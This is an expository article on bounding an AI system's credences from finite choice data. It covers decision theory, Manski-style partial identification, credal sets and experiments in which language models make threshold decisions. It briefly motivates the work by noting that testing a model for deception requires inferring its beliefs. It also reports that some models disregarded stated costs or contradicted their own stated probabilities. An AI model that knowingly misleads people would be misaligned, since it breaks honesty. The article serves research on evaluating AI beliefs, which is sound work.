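# Partial identification of AI credences from finite choice data

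## What a choice can reveal about a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured on the probability scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is 70% likely. Observers cannot see credences directly, but they can see behaviour, especially choices such as the insurance a household buys, the bet a gambler turns down, or the action an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes while the outcome is uncertain. From a handful of such choices, an observer can usually work out a range that contains the credence, but seldom its exact value.

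Econometricians call an unknown quantity partially identified when the data and the stated assumptions rule out some of its values but leave several open. These remaining values form the identified set. Point identification is the special case in which only one value remains.

The problem matters in practice for AI systems because several behaviours that safety researchers test for depend on what the system believes. Deception is the clearest example. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deception requires knowingly misleading someone. A test for it therefore needs some way of telling what the model believes.

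### Credence, utility and the expected utility rule

To reason from a choice back to a credence, the observer needs a theory of how the agent chooses. The standard theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. A menu is the finite set of options on offer in one decision, and each option u yields utility u(x) if outcome x comes about. An agent with probability function p then assigns the option an expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities:

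E_p(u) = Σ p(x) u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

The expected utility rule is to choose an option for which this number is highest. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, write the options that the rule permits from a menu A as

C_p(A) = {u ∈ A : E_p(u) ≥ E_p(a) for every a ∈ A}.

The rule permits more than one option when options tie. The choice data are a finite record of menus and of what the agent chose or rejected from each. An observer looks for every credence p under which the rule would have permitted those choices.

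### Beliefs as what makes sense of behaviour

In the 1920s, the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degrees of belief by the bets they would take. Later philosophers turned this method into an account of what belief is. According to this account, called interpretationism, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants, given all the physical facts about him and nothing about his mind. Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl's action at a given moment the highest expected utility of anything he could have done then. Under the Principle of Charity, those beliefs should also be roughly the ones the interpreter would have formed on Karl's evidence. Lewis took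 decision theory to be an orderly statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, rather than an import from a specialised science.

Donald Davidson had set out a version of the problem a year earlier. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) notes that Davidson's interpreter starts with only behaviour, while Lewis's starts with all the physical facts. For an AI system, Chalmers adds a third starting point, its computational facts, such as weights and activations. An observer who has only a finite list of an AI's choices is in the position of Davidson's interpreter, but with more limited evidence.

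Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to language models in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Smolin and Wilder quote their formulation, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald had already sketched the requirements for a good explanation of this kind in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). It must be sufficiently simpler than the alternative and predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. People pass this test, unlike apples. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept that an ascribed degree of belief predicts a model's choices and still deny that the model believes anything, but this dispute does not affect how the bounds are calculated.

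*Radical interpretation and decision theory*, an article on Lewis's and Davidson's project, argues that even complete preferences may not fix a credence uniquely. Both philosophers relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. According to the article, such a ranking fixes only the products of probability and utility.

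Two agents can have the same preferences and still disagree about whether a proposition E is more likely than not. For example, one agent might have credence 0.6 in E and 0.4 in not-E, with utilities −2 and 3, while another has credences 0.4 and 0.6, with utilities −3 and 2. For both agents, credence times utility is −1.2 for E and 1.2 for not-E, and both rank not-E above a neutral certainty and the neutral certainty above E. Adding finer propositions to the ranking does not settle which credences an agent has. Multiplying each of the first agent's credences by 1 + u/6, where u is the proposition's utility, and dividing the utility by the same factor gives the second agent's credences and utilities. This preserves the whole ranking as long as every utility is above −6.

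Leonard Savage's theory delivers a unique probability function, but it requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states of the world. Some of those acts are impossible, such as one with the same consequence whether or not a meteorite kills all of humanity. Mongin (2011) is more hopeful about decision theory as a whole, and argues that it overcomes some of the limits of everyday psychology. Mongin is arguing against the view, which he associates with Davidson, that decision theory cannot separate desire from belief empirically.

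In applied work, the observer usually avoids the dispute by setting the stakes, assuming how much the agent values them, and solving only for the credence.

### One ticket

Suppose an AI pays 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if an event E occurs and nothing otherwise. Let c be its credence in E, and suppose it values money linearly, so that every unit counts the same. If E occurs the AI is ahead by 0.70, and if not it is down by 0.30. The expected utility of buying is

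0.70c − 0.30(1 − c) = c − 0.30,

and the expected utility of declining is 0. Since the AI bought, c − 0.30 ≥ 0, so c ≥ 0.30. At exactly 0.30 the options tie and the rule permits either, which is why the inequality is not strict. The identified set is [0.30, 1]. An AI that is certain of E and an AI that thinks it 30 per cent likely could both have bought this ticket, and the purchase does nothing to tell them apart.

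This is a threshold decision, in which the stated payoffs make one of two actions better exactly when the credence exceeds a known number.

The calculation assumes that the AI has a single credence, follows the expected utility rule and makes no mistakes in choosing. If the AI had some chance of buying the ticket whatever its credence, one purchase would not rule out any credence. The calculation also assumes that the AI does not think buying the ticket makes E more or less likely, that its only options were buying and declining, and that declining carried no penalty. If declining had carried a penalty of 0.20, the purchase would have shown only that c − 0.30 ≥ −0.20, or c ≥ 0.10.

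The assumption about utility needs the most care. Suppose a unit lost weighs K times as much with the AI as a unit gained. It then buys when 0.70c ≥ 0.30K(1 − c), that is, when

c ≥ 0.30K / (0.30K + 0.70).

With K = 1 the threshold is 0.30, as before. With K = 2 it is 0.60/1.30, about 0.46, and with K = 0.5 it is 0.15/0.85, about 0.18.

Utility can also depend on the event itself, which economists call state-dependent utility. If money is worth twice as much to the AI when E occurs, as it might be if E were a cut in its operating budget, the gain counts double. The AI then buys when 1.40c ≥ 0.30(1 − c), so the threshold is 0.30/1.70, again about 0.18. Offering more tickets at other prices would not reveal this dependence. At any price π, such an AI buys when 2(1 − π)c ≥ π(1 − c), or equivalently when π ≤ 2c/(1 + c). For c = 3/17, this limit is 0.30. An AI with a credence of 3/17 that values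 money twice as much if E occurs therefore buys and declines the same tickets as an AI with a credence of 0.30 that values money equally whether or not E occurs.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

The economist Charles Manski built a research programme around making assumptions of this sort visible. Bounds are older than his work. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces them to Corrado Gini, who in 1921 bounded a regression coefficient when the data contain measurement error, and to Jacob Marschak and William Andrews, who in 1944 used economic reasoning to bound the parameters of production functions. The study of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, produced inequalities that a person's choices must satisfy if the person is optimising. From 1989 on, Manski contributed a systematic order of work. The researcher first finds out what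 the data imply with almost no assumptions and reports the identified set, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the set. This may produce a single value, but that is not the goal. Sensitivity analysis, as Molinari describes it, by contrast begins with a model strong enough to give one answer and then relaxes the more doubtful parts.

The ticket example can be analyzed this way, especially if we add one more observation. Suppose the same AI, with the same credence and utilities, declines a ticket on E at a price of 0.45.

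| Assumptions | Bought at 0.30 | Also declined at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| A credence lies between 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Add: expected utility rule, and more money is better | (0, 1] | (0, 1) |
| Add: the AI does not seek risk | [0.30, 1] | [0.30, 1) |
| Add: utility is linear in money | [0.30, 1] | [0.30, 0.45] |

A round bracket marks an end point that the set leaves out. The second row excludes only certainties, because an AI certain that E won't happen would never buy a ticket, and one certain that E will happen would never decline one. For any credence c in between, some K puts the threshold for the cheaper ticket exactly at c, so the AI buys that ticket and declines the more expensive one, which has a higher threshold. Ruling out risk-seeking means K is at least 1, which gives the lower bound of 0.30, because below that credence the cheaper ticket loses money on average. Assuming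 linearity as well leaves the lower bound unchanged and adds the upper bound of 0.45. Someone who accepts that an AI is not risk-seeking but doubts that it values money linearly should therefore keep only the lower bound.

Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more a researcher assumes, the less reason others have to believe the conclusion. The law is a maxim, not a theorem, and researchers must still judge which assumptions deserve belief. Molinari recalls that Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

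Bounds can also be wider than necessary. Sharp bounds contain every compatible value and no others. Under the assumptions of the last row, [0.30, 0.45] is sharp. The interval [0.20, 0.55] is also valid because it contains every compatible credence, but it is called an outer bound because it contains incompatible ones too. Outer bounds are often easier to compute, and this one is enough if the question is only whether the credence is below 0.6.

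Outer bounds can fail to reveal that an assumption is false. Suppose an AI buys a ticket at 0.30 but declines the same ticket at 0.20. The sharp bounds are c ≥ 0.30 and c ≤ 0.20, so the identified set is empty and at least one assumption must be false. An observer with an outer lower bound of 0.15 would report [0.15, 0.20] and miss the conflict. An unusual attitude to risk can't explain these choices. Buying at the lower price leaves the AI with more money in every outcome, so if it prefers more money and finds the ticket worth buying at 0.30, it should also buy at 0.20. Perhaps it made a mistake, its credence changed between the offers, or it took the low price as evidence against E.

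### Preferences and expectations together

If the utilities are also unknown, the identified set consists of pairs of utility and credence. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness.

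Manski considers two kinds of proposer. A selfish proposer maximises its own expected payoff, (1 − s)Q, where Q is the probability it assigns to the responder accepting. A fair-minded proposer maximises the expected product of the two payoffs, s(1 − s)Q. Either kind may hold any of three expectations about how Q rises with the offer.

| Expectation about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
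|---|---|---|
| Q = 1/2 + s, up to 1 | (1 − s)(1/2 + s) peaks at s = 1/4 | s(1 − s)(1/2 + s) rises up to s = 1/2 |
| Q = s/(1 − s), up to 1 | s, rising up to s = 1/2 | s², rising up to s = 1/2 |
| Q = s | s(1 − s) peaks at s = 1/2 | s²(1 − s) peaks at s = 2/3 |

Under the first two expectations, an offer of half or more is certain to be accepted, so offering more than half only lowers the proposer's expected utility. Four of the six types therefore offer exactly half. An even offer rules out the other two types, but both utilities and all three expectations are still possible. If we also assume selfishness, we can rule out the expectation in the first row, and if we instead assume fairness, we can rule out the one in the third, so two expectations remain in either case.

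Economists have commonly filled the gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible, because people forming expectations face the same inference problems as the economists who study them. Lewis's Principle of Charity raises a similar worry. It assumes that the agent's beliefs are reasonable before anyone has checked them, so the beliefs an interpreter infers may partly reflect that assumption. Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Researchers can also ask a language model for its probabilities, and Smolin and Wilder test whether one inferred degree of belief accounts for both its answers and its decisions.

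### When the belief state is itself a set

So far we have assumed that the AI has one precise credence and that only the observer is uncertain what it is. Many philosophers and statisticians doubt that a rational agent must have a precise credence in everything. They represent its belief state by a set P of probability functions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each function gives the opinions of one member. The agent's attitude to E is the set of values P(E) = {p(E) : p ∈ P}. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* calls the smallest and largest of these values the lower and upper envelope.

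The philosopher Isaac Levi maintained that declining to settle on a number for a credence can come from a clear judgement that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than from confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the 1985 passage in which he makes this point.

An agent with several probability functions may have several expected utilities for the same option, so it needs another rule of choice. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, permits an option u from a menu A if it maximises expected utility against the whole menu at once for at least one function in the set:

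there is a p ∈ P such that E_p(u) ≥ E_p(a) for every a ∈ A.

Maximality, in the definition of *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, compares options two at a time. It permits u unless some single rival has higher expected utility for every function in the set:

there is no a ∈ A such that E_p(a − u) > 0 for every p ∈ P.

An option u is E-admissible if at least one probability function in the credal set gives it at least as much expected utility as every rival. Maximality allows that function to differ from rival to rival. The two rules agree on a menu of two options, where u has only one rival, but they can differ on menus of three or more.

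An interval such as [0.30, 1] can therefore describe two different situations. In the first, the AI has a single credence, say 0.52, and the observer knows only that it lies somewhere in the interval. This AI buys a ticket on E at 0.40 and declines one at 0.60, and each further choice lets the observer narrow the interval, though the AI's belief doesn't change. In the second, the interval is the AI's own credal set. Both rules then permit the AI to buy or decline at either price, and an observer who reported a single number for its belief would be wrong, even after a thousand choices.

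For an agent of this kind, the purchase at 0.30 implies only that at least one function in P gives E a probability of 0.30 or more. A credal set with values for E from 0.05 to 0.35 is compatible with the purchase, as is one from 0.60 to 0.90, but one from 0.05 to 0.25 is not. The unknown is now a set, so the data yield a collection of compatible credal sets. The agent may even buy at 0.30 and refuse at 0.20, which no single credence could produce, provided that some function in P gives E a probability of at least 0.30 and another gives it at most 0.20.

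Rejection data, which record the options the agent ruled out, are more informative. Decadt and colleagues show that a credal set P agrees with a record 𝒜 of rejections under E-admissibility exactly when P ⊆ P(𝒜), where P(𝒜) contains every probability function that would by itself produce all the recorded rejections. If the AI definitely rejected declining the ticket at 0.30, then P(𝒜) consists of the functions with p(E) > 0.30, and every function in the AI's credal set must be among them. The set's values for p(E) might run from 0.31 to 0.32 or from 0.40 to 0.90, or the only value might be 0.75. Decadt and colleagues then make decisions with P(𝒜) itself, the largest compatible set, because it rejects the fewest options. This is sensible for a cautious decision-maker with incomplete information, but P(𝒜) is only one of infinitely many sets that could describe the AI's own state.

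## Nine threshold decisions by a language model

An experimenter can ask a language model to make many decisions about the same event, stating the payoffs each time. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with synthetic data in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, so they also knew the probability a well-informed forecaster should reach.

Each model was given a table of past samples and asked about a new one. Every sample had an outcome of 0 or 1 and zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many of its features were present. For each possible count, the table held 50 rows with exactly the intended share of positives, so tables ranged from 50 rows with no features to 300 rows with five. With no features, the task is to read off a frequency, so 17 positives in 50 rows give a probability of 0.34.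 The target probabilities ranged from 1/50 to 49/50, and each table came in five random row orders, which makes 245 tables for each number of features.

For each table, the model got one request for a probability and nine requests for a decision, all in separate prompts. The decision was whether to give the new sample the positive label, which we will call acting. A false positive cost c_FP, a false negative cost c_FN, and a correct label cost nothing. For a model with credence c in a positive outcome, acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of c × c_FN. Acting is therefore at least as good when

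c ≥ τ, where τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The two costs always added up to 10, ranging from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, so the thresholds τ were 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

### From a switch to an interval

Suppose a model acts at the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and holds back at 0.4 and above. At 0.3, the loss is 3 from wrongly acting and 7 from wrongly holding back, so acting implies 7c ≥ 3(1 − c), or c ≥ 0.3. At 0.4, the losses are 4 and 6, so holding back implies 6c ≤ 4(1 − c), or c ≤ 0.4. Every credence from 0.3 to 0.4 also fits the other seven decisions, so the identified set is [0.3, 0.4] and its bounds are sharp.

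Those seven decisions test the assumptions behind the interval, though they don't narrow it. Nine yes-or-no decisions have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Only ten fit a single credence, because a model with a single credence acts at every threshold, at none, or at only those below one of the eight gaps between thresholds. Nine fair coin tosses would produce one of these ten patterns about 2% of the time.

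The interval is as wide as the gap between thresholds. Credences of 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 all lead to the same nine decisions, and only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 could distinguish between them.

### Why the report should match the switch

Sun and colleagues asked for the probability under a quadratic score. A model that reports p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the outcome is positive and 1 − p² if it is negative. With credence c, the amount it expects to fall short of a perfect score is

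c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c),

which is smallest at p = c. Reporting the credence itself is therefore the best policy.

This score is closely related to the nine decisions. Rescale the costs so that they add up to 1, with a false positive costing τ and a false negative 1 − τ. Now treat a report of p as an instruction to act at every threshold up to p and hold back above it. If the outcome is negative, the instruction costs τ at each threshold up to p. If it is positive, it costs 1 − τ at each threshold above p. Adding up these costs over all thresholds and doubling them gives

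2∫₀^p τ dτ = p² and 2∫_p^1 (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − p)²,

which are the two quadratic penalties. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) sets out this calculation, and Sun and colleagues credit the general theorem to Schervish. A reported probability thus amounts to a decision at every threshold at once, and the nine decisions are a sample from that continuum.

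A model with a credence of 0.34 that reports 0.54 loses an expected 0.2² = 0.04 on the quadratic score. The report implies acting at thresholds τ between 0.34 and 0.54, where holding back is better given the model's credence. The expected loss from acting at each of these thresholds is τ − 0.34, and twice the integral of this loss over the range is also 0.04.

Because of the same relationship, yes-or-no answers can replace a number. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that a hidden probability affects each threshold loss only through which side of the threshold it falls on, so an observer who knows the side can compute the loss without seeing the probability.

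If a model has one credence and takes both the score and the costs at face value, its report should fall inside the interval its decisions imply.

### What the models did

For each of six combinations of model and reasoning setting, Sun and colleagues report the share of tables on which the nine decisions had a single switch point. The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through before it answers.

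| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

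Out of 245 five-feature tables for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 11, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4, and Qwen 3.6 on 136. Although Qwen 3.6 failed on more than half, it still did far better than random choice would.

Sun and colleagues compared the reported probability with the probability revealed by the switch in cases where there was a single switch. The two matched most closely for the three settings at the top of the table. They were further apart for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. For GPT-5.5, they matched less closely without reasoning than with it, even on tables with few features. For most settings, both measures became more erratic as the number of features grew.

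This comparison probably makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the tables on which their decisions conflicted. It should also allow for small gaps between a report and a single number read off the switch. These need not be inconsistencies, since reports of 0.31 and 0.39 fit a switch between 0.3 and 0.4 equally well.

A model that switches its decision only once can still have an inaccurate credence. Sun and colleagues measured regret, the expected loss from a decision beyond that of the best one, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. On the five-feature tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always switched once, but its average regret was 0.021. Of this, 0.017 came from reported probabilities that differed from the true ones.

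The "true" probabilities assume that only the number of features matters, which the prompt did not mention. A model could reasonably look for rows that match the new sample exactly. When two of five features are present, ten combinations share 50 rows, so each has about five exact matches. When Sun and colleagues recomputed regret using the frequency among exact matches as the benchmark, GPT-5.5's regret fell by 0.021, to about zero. The model apparently relied on exact matches or something close to them. An observer who assumed that it held the true probability would have misjudged its credence, much as an economist can go wrong by assuming rational expectations. The interval from the nine decisions does not depend on that assumption.

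### When the decisions conflict

Suppose instead that a model acts at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, holds back at 0.4, acts at 0.5 and holds back from 0.6 upwards. The decision at 0.4 implies c ≤ 0.4 and the one at 0.5 implies c ≥ 0.5. No credence satisfies both, so the identified set is empty.

One repair is to drop as few decisions as possible. For each candidate credence, we can count the decisions it contradicts:

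| Credence strictly between | Decisions contradicted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2 |

Credences below 0.2 or above 0.7 contradict at least three decisions. No credence fits all nine, but dropping either of two decisions makes the rest consistent. Dropping the decision at 0.5 leaves [0.3, 0.4], and dropping the one at 0.4 leaves [0.5, 0.6]. Since nothing in the data favours either, the repaired set is their union, [0.3, 0.4] ∪ [0.5, 0.6]. The whole range from 0.3 to 0.6 is only an outer bound, because it also includes the credences between 0.4 and 0.5.

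Economists use a similar count to measure how consistent a shopper's choices are. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes an index by Houtman and Maks, the largest share of a person's choices that fits rational behaviour. For the model's nine decisions, the index is 8/9, or about 0.89.

Taking a union also has a precedent in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (Masten and Poirier, 2018), which considers what researchers should do when data refute a model and its identified set is empty. Masten and Poirier look for the smallest relaxations of the model's assumptions that remove the conflict, then take the union of the resulting identified sets. They count a relaxation as smallest if tightening any part of it would bring the conflict back.

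Masten and Poirier's approach can keep intervals that dropping the fewest decisions would rule out. Suppose a model acts at thresholds up to 0.3, holds back from 0.4 to 0.8, and acts again at 0.9. Dropping the last decision leaves [0.3, 0.4]. Dropping the five decisions from 0.4 to 0.8 leaves [0.9, 1], and restoring any one of the five would make the set empty again. Masten and Poirier's approach would therefore keep both intervals, while dropping the fewest decisions keeps only [0.3, 0.4]. The second method adds the assumption that mistakes are rare, so one mistake is more believable than five.

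The repair also assumes that the credence stayed fixed while the model made an occasional mistake, but the credence may have varied, since each decision came from a separate prompt. Suppose it could be up to δ above or below a central value c in any prompt. The first conflicting sequence then requires c + δ ≥ 0.5 and c − δ ≤ 0.4. The smallest possible δ is 0.05, which leaves only c = 0.45, a value in the gap that the other repair rules out. In the sequence with the stray decision at 0.9, the same method needs δ = 0.25 and gives c = 0.65. A variation of 0.05 seems at least as plausible as a mistake, but one of 0.25 is harder to believe.

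Masten and Poirier stress that a refutation does not show which assumption failed. Here, the assumption of a precise credence may be the one that failed, since a model with a credal set could switch more than once without making any mistake. An observer who repairs an empty identified set should say which repair produced the answer.

### Did the models adopt the stated losses?

All these intervals assume that the model cares about the costs exactly as stated. If it gives false positives K times their stated weight relative to false negatives, its thresholds move, as the ticket buyer's did. It then acts when

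c/(1 − c) ≥ K × τ/(1 − τ).

With K = 2, for example, a switch between stated thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 means the credence is between about 0.46 and 0.57. The model switches once whatever K is, because the effective threshold rises with the stated one. A perfect single-switch rate is therefore no evidence that the model adopted the stated losses.

A better test is to give the model the probability and ask only for the decision. Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5.5, supplying the probabilities it had reported and leaving out the tables. With medium reasoning, its decisions always matched the best action under those probabilities. Without reasoning, they matched only 87.7% of the time, even though the model did not have to estimate anything. That was hardly better than the 87.0% when it reported and decided in separate conversations. Agreement was 89.9% when the table and the report both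 stayed in the conversation. Sun and colleagues think the model may have had real difficulty applying the costs, but they cannot rule out that it did not fully accept the probabilities they supplied.

Errors like these can be hard to see in a sequence of decisions. Disagreement on 13% of decisions averages 1.17 per table, while about 15% of GPT-5.5's tables without reasoning had more than one switch. If the two tests covered the same tables and every disagreement fell in a table with more than one switch, the model would have been wrong on about eight of the nine decisions in each of those tables. It is much more likely that many of the errors moved a single switch to the wrong place, producing an interval that looks valid but misses the reported probability.

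Smaller models do worse. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models of at most 12 billion parameters each on cases from 20 datasets. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone, then added costs and asked for a probability and a decision together. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response.

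Stating the costs also changed the probabilities. For these direct answers, they moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation between responses would explain. The thresholds are 0.1 apart, so a shift of that size moves a credence across at least one of them. The nine decisions may therefore reflect different credences. Fine-tuning reduced this problem but did not remove it.

A model's decisions can also look consistent when they barely depend on the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer a question only if their probability of being right exceeded a threshold t. When the prompt also asked for either an answer or the words "I abstain", raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the average abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. One model, OLMo 3, abstained so consistently that its decisions fit a credence below 0.5 on 483 of 500 questions.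 This might be sensible, since it got only 32% of those questions right when it had to answer. But the request to answer or abstain raised average abstention from 4% to 54% even when Moon stated no threshold, so much of the abstention came from the wording.

Without that request, no fixed credence could explain a model's decisions on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions. Moon also supplied the probability, and the models then averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

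Larger models have done the opposite, answering whatever the penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a penalty λ for wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when the model's credence c in its answer is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained at any penalty in this range. Taken at face value, their choices imply that they were at least 99% sure of almost every answer, including the wrong ones. They may have been that overconfident, or they may have disregarded the penalty, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) therefore judges each decision against the confidence the model stated.

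Strong models with reasoning do better. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models came closest to acting on the thresholds they were given, and GPT-5.5 making no errors when the probabilities were supplied is consistent with this. The result may not hold for tasks where a model has its own preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models only partly adopted the costs they were told to use in medical decisions.

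An observer can also use supplied probabilities to estimate K instead of assuming that it is 1. Suppose a model is told that the probability is 0.35, and it acts up to 0.3 and holds back from 0.4. The odds 0.35/0.65 must lie between K × 3/7 and K × 2/3, so K is between about 0.81 and 1.26. If the model makes the same nine decisions about a table, and the same K applies, the odds of its credence lie between 0.81 × 3/7 and 1.26 × 2/3, which puts its credence in about [0.26, 0.46]. This interval is twice as wide as [0.3, 0.4], but it is valid even if the model does not weigh the costs exactly as stated, provided that the model accepted 0.35 as its own credence.

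## Adding more paired choices: how fast the bounds close

Nine evenly spaced thresholds can place a language model's credence in an interval of width 0.1. Adding more thresholds can narrow the interval, but how much depends on where they are placed and how often the model answers wrongly.

### Where to put the thresholds

Suppose an AI has credence c in a single event, takes the stated payoffs at face value and makes no mistakes. After n threshold decisions, the identified set for c runs from the highest threshold at which the AI acted to the lowest at which it did not. The lower bound is 0 if it never acted, and the upper bound is 1 if it always acted.

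The evenly spaced thresholds 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, n/(n + 1) divide the scale from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal pieces, so the interval containing the credence has width 1/(n + 1). No other n thresholds fixed in advance can guarantee a narrower interval, because n + 1 pieces that add up to 1 cannot all be shorter than 1/(n + 1).

An experimenter who waits for each answer can narrow the bounds much faster by setting the next threshold at the midpoint of the current interval. Each answer then halves the interval, so its width after n answers is 2⁻ⁿ. If the AI's credence is 0.34, it holds back at a threshold of 0.5, acts at 0.25, holds back at 0.375 and acts at 0.3125. Five more answers leave an interval from about 0.3398 to 0.3418, which is 1/512 wide. No series of n yes-or-no questions can guarantee a narrower interval, because n answers have only 2ⁿ possible patterns and so can divide the scale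 into at most 2ⁿ pieces.

Sometimes the experimenter does not control the thresholds at all, for instance when the record comes from ordinary use. Suppose they are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The nearest threshold above c is more than t away if all n thresholds miss a stretch of length t, which has probability (1 − t)ⁿ. If we count the distance as 1 − c when no threshold lies above c, the expected distance is

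∫₀^(1−c) (1 − t)ⁿ dt = (1 − c^(n+1)) / (n + 1).

By the same argument, the expected distance to the nearest threshold below c is (1 − (1 − c)^(n+1)) / (n + 1). The expected width is the sum of the two:

(2 − c^(n+1) − (1 − c)^(n+1)) / (n + 1).

| Thresholds | Width after n | n = 9, c = 0.5 | n for a width of 0.01 or less, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grid | 1/(n + 1) | 0.1 | 99 |
| Midpoints | 2⁻ⁿ | about 0.002 | 7 |
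| Random | expected value above | about 0.2 | 199 |

Nine random thresholds also cut the scale into ten pieces with an average length of 0.1. The expected width is about twice that because a credence is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one.

### When the AI sometimes answers wrongly

Suppose the AI answers correctly with probability 0.8 at every threshold, independently each time. If it makes each of nine decisions once, it gets all nine right with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

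A mistake is most harmful under the midpoint method. If an AI with a credence of 0.34 wrongly acts at 0.5 and answers correctly afterward, the search ends at about [0.5, 0.502]. The mistake can't be detected from the record, because each of the 512 possible answer sequences leads to some interval. On the grid, many mistakes can be detected because they conflict with other answers.

The experimenter can ask m times at each threshold and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right answers is 0.5 or less, which is at least 0.3 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The probability of falling short by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²), which here is e^(−0.18m). The chance that any of nine majorities is wrong is at most nine times this. To keep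 it to 5%, we need

9e^(−0.18m) ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln(180)/0.18 ≈ 28.8.

That means 29 repeats at each threshold, or 261 decisions in all. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and a calculation with exact binomial probabilities shows that 15 repeats, or 135 decisions, are enough. The calculation is the same for the midpoint method, so the same number of decisions gives an interval of width 0.1 with the grid or 1/512 with midpoints.

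This comparison makes the midpoint method look better than it is, because the method soon reaches thresholds very close to the credence, where the two actions are almost equally good and mistakes are likely. If accuracy fell to 0.55, the bound for each threshold would be e^(−0.005m), and the same guarantee would take 1,039 repeats.

Repeats help only if the errors are independent. A language model set to always give its most probable answer would make the same mistake all 29 times, so the majority would be no more reliable than one answer. A systematic bias is worse. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.5 but weighs false positives twice as heavily as their stated cost. It then acts only at thresholds up to 1/3. At a threshold of 0.4 it should act but usually holds back, so more repeats make a wrong majority more likely, and the midpoint method closes in on 1/3 instead of 0.5.

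### What a growing record shows about a preference

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) considers a more general problem. An experimenter offers a subject more and more pairs of options and wants to recover the subject's whole preference, including how the subject ranks pairs the experimenter never offered.

A subject that chooses x over y may strictly prefer x or may be indifferent between them. Chambers and colleagues therefore count a preference as fitting the data if it ranks each chosen option at least as high as the one the subject passed over. By this standard, total indifference fits any data, so more choices cannot rule it out and the experimenter has to exclude it by assumption.

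Their main assumption is local strictness. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y, with x′ strictly better than y′. Indifference can still occur, but some small change to the options always breaks it.

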